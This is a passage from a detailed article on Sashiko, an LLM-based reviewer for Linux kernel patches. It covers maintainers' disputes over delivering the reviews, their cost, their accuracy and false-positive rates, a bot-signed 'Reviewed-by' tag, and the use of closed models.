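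A guide can also be incomplete or wrong. Fuad Tabba of Google wrote the guides for 64-bit Arm processors and for KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines. In *Citation Needed*, a proposal for the October 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference, Tabba (2026) wrote that when a guide has too little detail, the LLM guesses, and on a difficult subsystem it may report a bug based on a hardware detail that doesn't exist. A maintainer then has to spend time disproving it. Tabba considered such a report worse than a missed bug. His guides had helped the LLM find real bugs, but one claim in them had been wrong from the start and another had become wrong when the code changed.

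Gushchin suggested in March that subsystem maintainers should own the prompts and perhaps keep them in the kernel tree, the official collection of the kernel's files. Developers at a kernel summit earlier in 2026 supported moving them there but did not settle who would be responsible for them. Tabba proposed that each guide have a named owner, who could be someone other than the code's maintainer. The owner could cite a specification or source file for each claim, and tie each rule to a real patch with a known correct verdict. If a later edit to the guide made the LLM misjudge that patch, the owner would notice.

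Keeping the guides in the tree would also let a developer who changes how a lock works correct the guide in the same series, so reviewers would see both changes together. This would help keep the guides up to date, but it would give maintainers more text to look after. It wouldn't guarantee good reviews. Tabba acknowledged that nobody has an automatic way to check that an LLM with a correct guide will reach the correct verdict.

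### Who receives a review

At launch, developers could read Sashiko's reviews only on its public website. Konstantin Ryabitsev and SeongJae Park were already connecting the site to b4 and hkml, command-line tools that kernel developers use to handle patches from mailing lists. Some maintainers, including Andrew Morton, expected patch authors to read and answer the reviews even though nobody had sent the reviews to them.

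Developers can also run Sashiko on their own computers before posting a patch. One command reviews the latest commit without sending email or publishing anything. They need an account with an LLM provider, such as Google or Anthropic, and usually have to pay for it. The program sends that provider the patch and possibly a lot of other code. This hardly matters for a public patch, but it could matter if the patch is a driver for unannounced hardware.

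The July dispute was about email, the third route. Gushchin said in March that subsystems would have to opt in, and that each could have reviews sent to the author, the maintainers, a group of volunteers or everyone on the thread. He promised not to turn on public emails without a consensus among the subsystem's maintainers.

The choice of who receives Sashiko's reports determines who first has to check whether the comments are right. If only the maintainers receive a report, they can triage it and forward the good parts. Michael Walle asked for this on the flash memory list in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd* (Walle, 2026), because he feared that patch authors would otherwise respond to useless or wrong suggestions. He wrote on 1 July, two weeks before Laurent Pinchart's similar request led to Torvalds's post. Walle was also open to sending reports to everyone. Miquel Raynal, who had suggested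 using Sashiko because the maintainers' time was limited, preferred sending them to everyone (Raynal, 2026, in the same discussion).

Sending reports straight to the author saves the maintainers this work, but a newcomer may not be able to tell good advice from bad. Danilo Krummrich pointed out that if only the author sees the report, the next version of the patch may contain changes that the human reviewers never discussed. He wanted Sashiko's private emails to ask authors to raise the findings on the list before acting on them. A public reply avoids this problem, but everybody gets more email.

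The KVM developers chose to have Sashiko email its reviews to the patch author and copy their list. Christopherson (2026), *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@* says that maintainers will probably ask contributors to fix real flaws, but that contributors generally don't have to answer the bot. The media subsystem requires patch authors to resolve every bot report. If that rule covers Sashiko, the same review creates more work for a media developer than for a KVM developer.

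These settings apply to whole mailing lists, which don't match the way kernel work is divided. Sean Christopherson first wanted emails only for the part of KVM that runs on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Gushchin told him this wasn't possible and said he hadn't expected the matter to be so contentious. Christopherson had faced the prospect of getting more than 30 maintainers to agree.

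Gushchin explained in May that Sashiko combined the email policies of every list a patch was sent to, so one list's choice could lead to emails that another hadn't asked for. He hoped to identify a main list for each series, but said this wouldn't always work. In another case, Christopherson was answering Sashiko's comments on one of his patches when he noticed that most people on the thread had never received them. Gushchin replied that the settings specified this, and that replying to everyone might cause friction because some developers were "very vocal anti-AI folks".

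Lists can also choose to receive a message when Sashiko finds nothing wrong. One developer who used the tool complained about these messages, and Gushchin answered that each subsystem could choose whether to get them. The developer replied that he still got all of them because he downloaded the list's discussions.

### Cost, repeat runs and large patches

LLM providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) includes the summary line from one of Sashiko's reviews. For a single patch, the LLM took in 1,795,946 tokens, produced 2,506, and reported one problem, of high severity.

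Nearly all the cost of that review therefore came from input, with more than 700 tokens read for every token written. Much of the input was probably repeated text, because an LLM with no memory between steps has to receive the patch and its earlier findings again at each step. If a provider charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the review would have cost about $3.62, including 3 cents for output. At that rate, reviewing a series of 14 patches would cost about $51. Reviewing each of the 13,000 changes in a typical 2019 release once would cost about $47,000, and many patches go through several versions. Google can easily afford this, but a volunteer probably can't. However, one review may not be typical, and providers often discount repeated text.

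A second review of the same patch may produce different results. An LLM usually picks each token partly at random, and one different choice early on can lead it to open a different file and follow another line of inquiry. Sashiko's developers warn in the README that it may find a bug in one run, then miss it or find other bugs in the next. A patch author can fix everything in the first report, post a revised version, and then receive new comments on lines that haven't changed.

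Running Sashiko more than once would catch more bugs. If each run had an even chance of spotting a particular bug, and the runs were independent, two runs would find it 75% of the time. But two runs cost twice as much and produce more false positives. A report with no findings is weak evidence that a patch is sound. Raynal told the flash memory developers that they shouldn't require an empty report before merging a patch.

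Large patches and long series tend to get worse reviews because an LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to overlook more as that text grows. In January, before Sashiko's launch, Mason changed his prompts to split large patches into pieces and review each separately. Mason (2026) reported in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates* that this caught more bugs and often used fewer tokens, because the LLM no longer had to receive the whole patch at every step. But the LLM starts each piece from scratch, so it may have to look up the same function several times. It may also miss a fault that depends on two distant pieces. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally*, a guide for networking developers, recommends the split version for large patches and describes the older single prompt as good enough for small and medium ones.

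Giving the LLM more of the surrounding code also has mixed effects. It can replace guesses with facts and reveal bugs that aren't visible in the patch, but it costs more and can lead the LLM to report more problems in old code. Another tradeoff is how sure the LLM should be before it reports something. Gushchin believed, though he had no firm figures, that Mason's prompts had originally missed real bugs because they leaned towards avoiding false positives. He believed Mason was now relaxing them a little.

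Gushchin also considered using the severity estimates to decide who got which findings. Authors would get everything, including spelling mistakes, while maintainers would get only serious problems such as crashes and memory corruption. This would spare maintainers a lot of trivia, but it wouldn't protect them from a confident report of a serious bug that doesn't exist, because the same LLM decides both whether a bug is real and how severe it is.

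## How accurate Sashiko's reviews are

Sashiko's developers have a fairly good test of how many bugs it misses. The number of wrong reports it makes is much less certain, and in May 2026 two experienced maintainers gave nearly opposite estimates.

### The test on 1,000 known bugs

When kernel developers fix a bug, they are supposed to add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced the bug. The stable team uses these lines to work out which older kernels need the fix. The lines also link thousands of known bugs to the changes that caused them, so anyone can review one of those changes as if it were new and see whether the review catches the bug.

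Sashiko's developers did this with the 1,000 most recent fixes that had such a line, without removing the hard cases. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs using Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to its "About" page. In March, Gushchin put the figure at 53% and said it had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. He credited the improvement to better models, a better review procedure and better subsystem prompts.

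With 1,000 bugs, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way, so the decimal place means little. The figure may also be somewhat too high if the developers tuned their prompts on the same bugs they used for the final count. But Gushchin pointed out that some of the bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code, so no reviewer could reach 100%.

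Gushchin expected some people to find 53% unimpressive, and noted that human reviewers had missed 100% of these bugs. In the project's README, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the developers concluded that Sashiko was "in some sense" already above the human level. The 100% figure is correct, but it follows from how they chose the sample. If a reviewer catches a bug on the mailing list, the author corrects the patch before anyone merges it, and nobody writes a "Fixes:" line. Only bugs that human reviewers had missed could enter the sample, so their miss rate had to be 100%.

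Suppose patches contain 1,000 bugs and human reviewers catch 900 of them before merging. The other 100 end up in a sample like this one, where the humans score 0% and Sashiko finds about 53. Sashiko might still be far worse than people at finding the 900 that reviewers caught, because this test doesn't measure how many of those it would find.

The result is still good evidence for adding Sashiko to human review. Paf (2026), in the LWN comment *False positive identification rate*, argued that reviewers had missed these bugs, which were important enough for somebody to fix later. Catching half of them before they reach users would be worth a lot.

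But this test can't show Sashiko's false positive rate, because every change in the sample had a known bug and the developers counted only whether Sashiko found it. A program that flagged every line of every patch would have scored 100%. In reply to Paf, iabervon (2026) added in *False positive identification rate* that a convincing false report can lead a developer to change correct code and break it. If Sashiko catches half of the bugs in a set of patches but its other comments lead developers to add twice as many, the code gets worse.

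### The developers' estimates of false positives

False positives are harder to count than missed bugs because somebody has to establish that a reported bug doesn't exist. In March Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect commits, since any bug Sashiko reported in one of them would be a false positive. Stoakes wasn't sure the kernel had any, "certainly not mine". Gushchin said the same of his own commits and agreed that this was the difficulty.

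Gushchin's impression at launch was that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or reported too many trivial issues. The developers said in the README that limited manual checks put the false positive rate "well within 20% range" and that most of those cases were in a grey zone. The README had included this estimate since about the time of the launch, but many people outside the kernel probably first saw it in July, when Ars Technica repeated it in the report excerpted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux*.

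The developers don't say in the README how many reviews they checked or who judged them, so the 20% figure is closer to an informed impression than a measurement.

Developers' replies to Sashiko's emails could provide more data on its accuracy, but counting them could easily mislead. Because subsystems choose whether to receive the emails, developers who like the tool would probably be overrepresented. Developers may also thank the bot for finding a real bug but ignore a silly comment. Suppose half of 1,000 findings are real, and developers answer 90% of the real ones but only 16% of the false ones. About 85% of the answered findings would then be real. The count could instead understate Sashiko's accuracy if developers fix real bugs without replying and write back only to argue. Some may also accept a doubtful comment because it is quicker than arguing.

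A single percentage also doesn't show how much work each mistake causes. A false report of memory corruption usually takes more work to deal with than a false report of a spelling mistake, because nobody can safely dismiss it at a glance.

### What maintainers saw

The maintainers' own estimates are from memory and vary widely. On 16 May, in *Stop false review statements*, Krzysztof Kozlowski (2026) objected to Sashiko's use of a review tag and put its false positive rate at "roughly" 80–90%. He accepted that Sashiko found real bugs but considered the rest of its output useless. Guenter Roeck replied that roughly 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true. After several weeks of Sashiko's reviews, he trusted them significantly more than human ones.

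Lorenzo Stoakes, who works on memory management, had a mixed view. The day after Sashiko's launch, he wrote that it had got "quite a bit wrong" and was much noisier than Chris Mason's prompts run through Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Later that day he guessed that the comments on one of his own patch series were about half signal and half noise. He still called them very useful, because they had led him to fix several bugs. Within a week he was giving the same estimate for Sashiko's individual comments in general. When Andrew Morton wanted to rely on Sashiko's reviews, Stoakes suggested waiting until more than 90% of its comments were useful.

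In April, Matthew Brost said that Sashiko was right about half the time in the graphics subsystem too, and that even its wrong comments were generally helpful because they raised questions about assumptions in the patches. Morton (2026), in *khugepaged: mTHP support*, replied that keeping bugs out of Linux was so important that he would be happy with "a lot less than 50%". Mauro Carvalho Chehab thought that even 20–30% could be enough if Sashiko was good at finding security holes.

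### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. In March, Morton went through his own emails to the memory management list that mentioned Sashiko. Patch authors had replied to 22 emails saying that changes were needed and to two saying that they weren't. One reply was unclear, and ten to fifteen emails had no answer yet. Morton called this a very high hit rate. Stoakes (2026), in *mm/huge_memory: refactor zap_huge_pmd()*, counted ten unanswered emails as misses and got 22 out of 35, or about 63%. He also objected that Morton counted a whole review as a hit if at least one comment in it was right.

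Both men could be right about the same reviews. If each comment has an even chance of being valid, and the comments are independent, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. An author who judges a review by whether it helped at all will then be much happier than one who has to answer every comment.

The false positive rate, meaning the share of reports that are wrong, also depends on how many real bugs the patches contain. Suppose Sashiko makes one false report per patch everywhere. In a subsystem where it also finds four real bugs per patch, 20% of its reports are false. In a subsystem where it finds one real bug in every four patches, 80% are false. The first subsystem's maintainer would describe Sashiko as Roeck did and the second's as Kozlowski did, even though it makes the same number of false reports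 per patch in both.

Kozlowski and Roeck work on different code. Kozlowski was writing as a maintainer of devicetree, the files that describe a board's hardware to the kernel. Whether such a file is correct often depends on the chip's manual, which the LLM may not have. Roeck was writing about the hwmon and watchdog subsystems, which cover temperature and fan sensors and the timers that restart a frozen machine. The drivers in these subsystems are mostly ordinary C code, with faults such as missing error checks that a reviewer can often see without a manual. This difference is a plausible explanation for the two men's differing judgments, but nobody in the exchange tested it by having them judge the same reviews.

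Better evidence suggests that Sashiko's accuracy differs between programming languages. Most of the kernel is in C, and newer parts are in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Danilo Krummrich, who likes Sashiko, told Gushchin that it raised more false alarms on Rust code and was worse at finding real bugs there. It sometimes misinterpreted code where Rust calls C. Gushchin suspected that the LLM was trained on relatively little Rust kernel code. Krummrich added that LLMs seem particularly good at finding memory errors, which Rust code mostly doesn't have. That raises the share of Rust reports that are false alarms, even if the LLM handles both languages equally well.

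The type of bug and the choice of model matter too. In the May discussion, Gushchin wrote that models differ in which bugs they find and how many false positives they produce, and that complex locking problems were hard even for the best models. Stoakes also gave his estimate two months before Kozlowski and Roeck gave theirs, and the developers were constantly changing Sashiko.

People also disagree about whether a correct but unwanted remark counts as a false positive. Ted Ts'o reported that the ext4 file system's core developers found Sashiko's reviews quite good, but complained that it raised old problems unrelated to the patch, suggested fixes that were weaker than its bug reports, and flagged things they didn't care about. One example was a race in the code for readahead, in which the kernel predicts which data a program will need next. Two tasks could interfere with each other there,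 but this would only make the prediction less accurate. Ts'o treated such remarks as a minor annoyance in a useful tool, though a busier maintainer might call them noise.

One reader commenting on LWN (2026) defended a report of a fault that was impossible in the current code but might become possible later, arguing that the author could at least add a comment to warn the next developer. Readers also brought up Coverity, an older checking tool whose makers aimed for fewer than 20% false positives and considered more than 30% bad. One argued that Sashiko could be allowed a higher rate because it understands more of the code. Another disagreed because a false report takes the same work to check whichever tool produced it. That seems right for each false report, although a tool that finds deeper bugs may justify more of that work.

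### Reports of bugs that were already there

Pre-existing bugs are the only arguably unwanted findings that anyone has counted. Brian Exelbierd, the Microsoft employee whose study of memory management reviews appears above, started from the argument between Morton and Stoakes. He suspected that some of the frustration came from telling patch authors about other people's bugs.

Of the 406 patch series he collected on 1 April, 252 had reviews with findings. The full text was available for 204 of these reviews, which contained 466 findings, or a little over two per review. An LLM wrote the scripts he used to sort the findings, which searched for about 50 patterns, such as "not introduced by this patch". The scripts themselves used no LLM, so they sort the same text the same way every time. If a finding matched pre-existing and other categories, they counted it as pre-existing.

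In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, Exelbierd warned that the average is misleading. The 9% of findings that described pre-existing bugs averaged only about 12 words per review, but most reviews had no such findings, and in a few they made up 75–82% of the text. Most patch authors would therefore never notice the problem, while a few would get a review mainly about somebody else's code.

He checked for repeated reports using another 500 patch series from the main kernel mailing list. Across 16 subsystems, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a repeat, and both were on similar patches by the same author.

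In the comments on LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026), a reader gave an example that the scripts miss, a review entirely about old problems, half of it about lines the patch didn't change. Exelbierd confirmed that his scripts wouldn't have recognized the problems as old, because he had deliberately not used an LLM to judge the findings. Kernel developer Paul McKenney commented that such bugs still need fixing, though perhaps not by the person who sent the patch, especially a newcomer.

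Exelbierd's 9% allows a rough check of how much the definition matters. Adding it to the README's upper limit of 20% gives about 29%. The samples differ and 9% is an undercount, but counting old bugs as false positives still seems unlikely to explain all of the difference between the README's figure and Kozlowski's. It could explain a larger part of the difference between the README's figure and Stoakes's.

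### What the error rate costs

An invented example shows why these numbers mattered so much in the argument over triage. Suppose Sashiko reports ten findings on a patch series, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Without triage, the patch author spends two and a half hours checking all ten. With triage, a volunteer or maintainer checks all ten and forwards only the real ones, and the author then spends 15 minutes understanding each of those. The table uses 10% as an optimistic case, the README's upper limit of 20%, and 85%, the middle of Kozlowski's range.

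| Share of findings that are false | Real findings | Author's time without triage | Triager's time | Author's time with triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 150 min | 150 min | 135 min |
| 20% | 8 | 150 min | 150 min | 120 min |
| 85% | 1.5 on average | 150 min | 150 min | about 23 min |

Two and a half hours of triage saves the author 15 minutes if 10% of Sashiko's findings are false, and more than two hours if 85% are. Without triage, the author spends about 17 minutes checking findings for each real bug at the 10% rate and 100 minutes at the 85% rate.

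Under these assumptions, triage always increases the total time. It could save time only if the triager were faster than the author. To break even, the triager would have to check each finding in 1.5 minutes if 10% of findings were false, 3 minutes if 20% were, or just under 13 minutes if 85% were. An expert could plausibly check a finding in 13 minutes, but hardly in 1.5.

The result is different for new contributors. Stoakes noted that Sashiko's reports are often so complicated that it takes an expert to tell whether they matter. If a newcomer needs an hour per finding and 20% of findings are false, having an expert triage them first saves time overall when the expert spends less than 12 minutes on each. That may be realistic, but experts have the least time to spare.

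## Maintainers divide over automated reviews, March to May 2026

Four days after Gushchin announced Sashiko, Andrew Morton told memory management developers that their patches would have to pass its review. The argument began in replies to nine patches that Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the sub-maintainers under Morton, had posted on 19 March to clean up an overcomplicated function. Morton pointed him to Sashiko's questions about the patches and complained of repeatedly merging patches and then seeing a list of possible problems half a day later.

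Morton first suggested that authors post a series, wait a day, read the AI review, perhaps send a new version, and wait another day. On 21 March he said he wouldn't apply a series "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted". He would also hold back any series that Sashiko failed to apply to its own copy of the kernel.

Stoakes (2026) replied, "Andrew, for crying out loud," in *mm/huge_memory*. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series, and Sashiko couldn't apply two of them, though both applied to Morton's tree. Gushchin had already said that Sashiko couldn't yet remove an old version of a series before trying a new one. Morton often merged early versions, so a revised series could fail to apply even if its author had done nothing wrong.

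The other condition worried Stoakes more, because he thought only about half of Sashiko's comments were valid. In his replies on the next version of the series, he gave examples of comments he was ignoring. One was a question about whether similar functions had the same bug, which Sashiko had labelled a high-priority regression though it was really a suggestion for future work. Another was about a possible crash in code that would run only after a separate kernel bug had made the system unstable.

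David Hildenbrand agreed with Stoakes. He found the output occasionally useful but a pain to dig through, and he was particularly annoyed when a new version of a patch got more bad comments. Pedro Falcato objected that it made no sense to require an LLM's approval when the subsystem didn't formally require a human maintainer's review.

Morton answered that the first rule was "don't add bugs", and that Sashiko found bugs. He thought people should spend the time to check its findings even if only half were right. If this meant merging less code with fewer bugs, he considered that a good trade. He admitted that he was still working out how to fit the tool into the process.

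### How much human review patches were getting

Morton rejected Falcato's comparison, saying that very little unreviewed code reached the mainline. Other developers then counted unreviewed commits. Mike Rapoport measured the share of memory management commits that had neither a Reviewed-by nor an Acked-by line, excluding DAMON, a memory monitoring tool whose patches Morton treated as a special case. The share fell from 40% in version 6.15 to 13% in 6.19. Rapoport credited the fall to the appointment of sub-maintainers in 2025.

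Stoakes applied a stricter test, which required a sub-maintainer to have approved or written each patch. Of 1,358 commits from 6.15 to the unfinished 7.0, 229 (about 17%) failed. A few people did much of the reviewing. Of the 2,284 reviewed commits that Morton had handled since 6.15, Hildenbrand had reviewed or acknowledged 21% and Stoakes 16%. Stoakes had reviewed less for a couple of months because of burnout and disagreement with the subsystem's review policy.

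These numbers weaken Morton's case for treating Sashiko differently. Rapoport argued that if fewer bugs are worth a delay, Morton should also be willing to wait for human reviewers, who can see when a patch will make the code hard to maintain. Stoakes added that reviewing every patch twice would also find more bugs, just as a national speed limit of 5 mph would save lives. Morton showed that checking Sashiko's findings has value, but not that it is a better use of Hildenbrand's time than reading another patch.

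Gushchin didn't support Morton's rule either. He thought it was reasonable to make authors address critical and high-severity concerns from an LLM, but not everything it raised, especially since its output could change from run to run. He also said that what one subsystem accepts can be bad practice in another, and that an LLM can't easily work this out from the code. He wanted each subsystem to write its expectations into the prompts.

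Stoakes proposed something similar. He wanted Morton to leave the matter to sub-maintainers, drop the test of whether Sashiko could apply a series, and stop requiring an answer to every point. Sub-maintainers would consider only critical and high-severity findings that they could confirm quickly. The main difference was that under Stoakes's plan an expert would decide which findings mattered before anyone had to act on them. His "high-priority regression" shows why he wanted this, since a severity filter would have let it through.

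The thread ended without a formal decision. LWN's article about it, *The role of LLMs in patch review*, noted that the question of how and when to adopt Sashiko could matter to many other parts of the kernel. In April, DAMON maintainer SeongJae Park proposed a guideline on AI reviews for that part of the subsystem alone (Park 2026, *Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*). By mid-May, Morton was preparing to step down as memory management maintainer, according to LWN's *Leading items*.

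Morton's later behaviour suggests that he had dropped the strict rule, at least for early testing. On 30 June he queued a series in mm-new, the first of his testing trees, although Sashiko "did find a lot to talk about". He said the patches had received reasonable review and he wanted to start testing them. A month later he added two fixes to the same tree and asked whether he should worry about a Sashiko report on them. Patches in mm-new can still change or be removed before they reach Torvalds, so Morton may have remained stricter about what he sent to Torvalds.

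### The May summit

In May, developers discussed automated review at their annual summit on storage, filesystems and memory management. Chuck Lever, who maintains the kernel's NFS file server, complained about having to resend an 18-patch series seven or eight times, which comes to between 126 and 144 additional patch emails.

Random variation in an LLM's output could cause much of this. Suppose each patch independently has a 10% chance of drawing a new comment each time its author posts the series. An 18-patch series would then get through a round without new comments only 15% of the time, so an author who kept resending it until that happened would need between six and seven rounds on average, even if every comment after the first round were wrong. A single patch would need only about 1.1 rounds. Requiring a clean report is therefore much harder on long series, and authors need some way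 to dismiss a comment without reposting the whole series. Morton's rule provided one by letting them refute a comment instead of changing the code.

Christoph Hellwig, a longtime filesystem and storage developer, disliked the wordiness of the automated reviews and the extra round trips they caused on the mailing list. Authors could avoid some of those round trips by running the review privately before posting, if they had access to a suitable LLM.

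Jonathan Corbet worried that LLMs would take work away from beginners. Small, obvious fixes have traditionally given newcomers a way into the kernel, and an LLM can now find and often make them. The loss is easy to miss because the project gets the fix either way, but the person who would have made it learns nothing, and the kernel may have one fewer reviewer in five years.

### A bot signs "Reviewed-by"

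On 15 May Sashiko's bot emailed a "Reviewed-by:" line for a patch in which it had found nothing wrong. Gushchin had asked Guenter Roeck before turning this feature on for Roeck's hwmon subsystem. But the email also reached Krzysztof Kozlowski, who objected the next morning under the subject *Stop false review statements*. Kozlowski wrote that a bot could not make a reviewer's statement and that he would reject every such tag.

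Roeck asked which rule stopped an AI agent from giving a review tag. He knew of none, although the kernel had a policy on contributions made with AI. Kozlowski quoted the documentation, in which a reviewer declares "I state that", gives a "statement of opinion", and is an "interested reviewer" who has done the work. He argued that a tool can do none of this, and that in English a reviewer is a person. He later added that neither a dog nor a hammer is a reviewer. Roeck still considered this Kozlowski's opinion, and said he would ignore Kozlowski's rejections in the subsystems he maintained until somebody wrote an explicit policy.

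Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's email tools, had a more practical objection. Those tools treat the name on a review tag as a person who has taken some responsibility for the change, and many of them copy that person on later messages about the code. If the address belongs to a bot, bug reports sent to it may not reach anyone. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads the stable kernel team, agreed that automated tools shouldn't add such tags.

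Gushchin said he had only wanted to save maintainers from having to visit the website to learn that a review had finished without findings. He wasn't attached to the tag and paused it. He had thought it acceptable partly because tools had long appeared in "Reported-by:" lines, but Kroah-Hartman pointed out that those lines record problems a tool found. Kroah-Hartman suggested writing an ordinary sentence, which the kernel's scripts wouldn't pick up, to say that the tool had found no problems and include a link. Gushchin accepted less than eight hours after Kozlowski's first message.

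Corbet, who had written the text Kozlowski quoted, joined the thread the next day. He said he hadn't been thinking about automated reviewers when he wrote it, so he couldn't claim that it ruled them out. But he and everyone who agreed to it had been thinking of people, and he thought extending it to bots was "a stretch". His account supports both Kozlowski's view of what the rule was for and Roeck's complaint that nobody had spelled it out. The thread ended after 55 messages without the explicit policy Roeck wanted.

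Several developers proposed other tags, including "AI-analysed-by" and, from Corbet, "Scanned-by". Kozlowski saw no use for them, since the kernel's history doesn't record that a patch passed a style checker. Ted Ts'o noted that "Scanned-by" wouldn't show what the scan had found, and preferred to link to the discussion. Developers had evidently been crediting tools without a special tag, as Mauro Carvalho Chehab searched the history and found 138 lines that mentioned Sashiko, 4,267 that mentioned Coverity and 13,140 that mentioned Smatch, another code checker.

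Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers at Intel, said a favourable AI review is harder to use than a critical one. A maintainer can check a reported bug against the code, but a favourable review leaves nothing to check, and its value depends on which LLM produced it and how much computing it used. Human reviewers build up a record over time, whereas the model behind the name "Sashiko" can be a different one next month. Parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to take part in every change, and Nikula expected that requirement to stay even if kernel developers found a way to record AI reviews.

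### Pinchart's objection to compulsory answers

Laurent Pinchart joined the same thread a few hours after it began. He first conceded that maintainers could decide how much to trust an LLM, as they already do with human reviewers. They trust some reviewers' tags so much that they barely look at the patch, and ignore other reviewers' tags completely.

He still thought bots were different. The kernel needs more skilled reviewers, and nobody starts out skilled. He was happy for beginners to give review tags and miss things as long as they tried to improve, because their reviews would become more valuable with time. Bots produce reviews on a much larger scale and don't learn from the replies, although their developers may fix a tool when people point out false positives, and companies may train better LLMs.

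Pinchart would not take an LLM's review tag as a sign that a patch was ready. He called the tag misleading and "at best" free advertising for companies that make closed-source tools. He said maintainers were free to get AI reviews and act on them, and could decide for themselves how useful the reviews were and whether using such tools was compatible with the ethics of free software. Because he considered that ethical decision personal, he was "strongly against forcing patch authors to act on automated LLM review".

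Pinchart's argument about learning holds for a single exchange but is weaker over several months. Chris Mason had already improved his prompts by reading developers' replies, and Gushchin planned to give Sashiko access to earlier versions of a patch and their discussion. Pinchart had allowed for such improvements, and his point still holds for the person who writes the correction. A newcomer who learns a locking rule from a reviewer may become a colleague who can explain it to others, but explaining it to Sashiko helps only if somebody else uses the reply to improve the prompt.

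A developer who objects to proprietary LLMs on ethical grounds would have the same reason not to work with one even if Sashiko never made a mistake. But it is unclear how much this objection covers. If Sashiko finds a real memory leak and a maintainer asks the patch's author to fix it, the author is answering a person about a fault that anyone can see in the code. Pinchart's wording allows maintainers to act on AI reviews, so it seems to allow this too. It rules out sending the author the raw report and demanding an answer. Someone who is willing to read the AI's output therefore has to do so first, which is what Pinchart asked for in July.

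Chehab, one of the two people in charge of the media subsystem, disagreed with him the same day. As a maintainer, he wanted patch authors to take reports from any bot into account, whatever technology it used and whoever paid for it. He preferred open-source tools but thought the kernel couldn't ignore possible security holes just because of where a report came from.

Yet Chehab wasn't happy with Sashiko's emails. The only report he had received on his own work consisted of nine replies to a 13-patch series. It found some real issues, but it also included false positives and explained why he had made his own changes. He wanted one short email per series that listed security problems first, then other major and medium issues, and left out anything existing bots report. He and Pinchart both wanted less unfiltered output, but only Pinchart objected to making authors deal with it.

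### An open program with a closed model

Kozlowski had called Sashiko "completely closed-source", which Gushchin said was untrue, since only the LLM behind the public service was closed. The service used Gemini because, as far as he knew, open models weren't as good, and running one at that scale would take a lot of hardware. Kozlowski replied that the closed LLM was the part that did the reviewing.

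Chehab would have preferred an open model even if it was weaker. He didn't mind receiving reviews from Gemini, but he wanted to run the same kind of review on his own graphics card before he posted a series. He suggested that Google could also donate computing for open models. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, said he was already using the open model Qwen3.6 on his own machine and finding plenty of real bugs.

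Kroah-Hartman thought developers should take Google's free credits for now if each subsystem's maintainers wanted the reviews. He wrote that the networking, BPF and graphics developers had been getting AI reviews from "who-knows-what model" for some time, and that the results were what mattered.

Gushchin had tried running Sashiko with a local model on his laptop and found it far too slow. Reviews used an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch, nearly twice as many as in the $3.62 example above, so the typical cost is probably higher. He defended the cost of Sashiko's many stages because, in his experience, an LLM that has spotted a memory leak no longer checks locking properly, so a single pass misses too much.

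Ts'o looked up speeds for local models and found that a MacBook costing $5,000 or $6,000 could produce about 32 tokens a second with a mid-sized open model. If every token took that long, reviewing one patch would take 31 hours. The real time would be shorter, since most of Sashiko's tokens are input, which computers process much faster than output. Still, Gushchin believed local hardware was several orders of magnitude too slow, and said Sashiko's reviews took longer than a couple of minutes even on production hardware.

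Chehab hoped for a lighter review that took a couple of minutes per patch and caught most of the major problems. Gushchin doubted that open models could do this yet. Tarreau's experience shows that a local model can find real bugs, but not how many it misses. Neither Chehab nor Gushchin had tested an open model on the known bugs that Sashiko's developers had used with Gemini. Gushchin said he was very interested in such results, and Chehab offered to run some benchmarks if Gushchin shared his code for local models.

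Ts'o thought Sashiko raised no new question of principle. Intel's Zero-day bot, which tests kernel patches, was closed source and copied its reports to the main kernel mailing list. Developers had accepted it because the reports were useful and Intel was paying for expensive hardware, although there had been "some grumbling in the bar" at a conference. He wanted to treat Sashiko the same way. The ext4 developers had first tried sending its reviews only to the patch author and the maintainer, and now planned to copy them to their whole list.

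Pinchart answered that the two systems were "the complete opposite" of each other. Intel's bot was a closed program that ran open tools, such as compilers and static analysers, while Sashiko was an open program that ran a closed tool. He thought Coverity might be a better comparison.

A patch author who gets a compiler warning from Intel's bot can run the same compiler, reproduce the warning, and check that a fix removes it. If Sashiko reports a bug, the author can read the code and judge whether the bug is real, but can't repeat the analysis without paying for access to Gemini, and may get a different answer even then. If Intel stopped running its bot, developers would still have the tools it runs. Pinchart's answer is weaker against Ts'o's other example, Coverity, which is itself a closed analysis tool.

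### Whose inbox

Some of the anger in May was about unsolicited email. Subsystems could choose their own settings, but this didn't help Kozlowski much because he still got Sashiko's messages when he downloaded a list's discussions. He wanted them to go only to the maintainer, or to the maintainer and the author. Another developer turned out to have added Kozlowski's address to the devicetree settings, and Gushchin then removed it.

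Roeck wanted the opposite for his subsystems, with every review going to the author and the list. Other people had complained that they were copied on a patch but never saw Sashiko's reply to it, and he called the situation "a perfect lose-lose". Ts'o suggested that if a patch went to several lists and only ext4 had asked for reviews, Sashiko should send its review to the author, the ext4 maintainer and the ext4 list, but not to the other lists or the dozen or so other maintainers. This would spare people who don't want the emails, but they might then review a patch without knowing that Sashiko had found a bug in it.

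The KVM developers had similar trouble over the delivery of reviews on their own list. They told contributors that they generally didn't have to answer the bot. This gave contributors the freedom Pinchart wanted for them, without requiring anyone to screen the reviews first.

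## The Software Freedom Conservancy's recommendations of June 2026

In May, Laurent Pinchart argued that kernel developers should decide for themselves whether using a proprietary LLM was compatible with the ethics of free software. On 18 June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) took a similar position in 14 recommendations for people who contribute to FOSS. The recommendations are mostly about AI that writes code, but Pinchart cited them in July when he asked for triage of Sashiko's comments.

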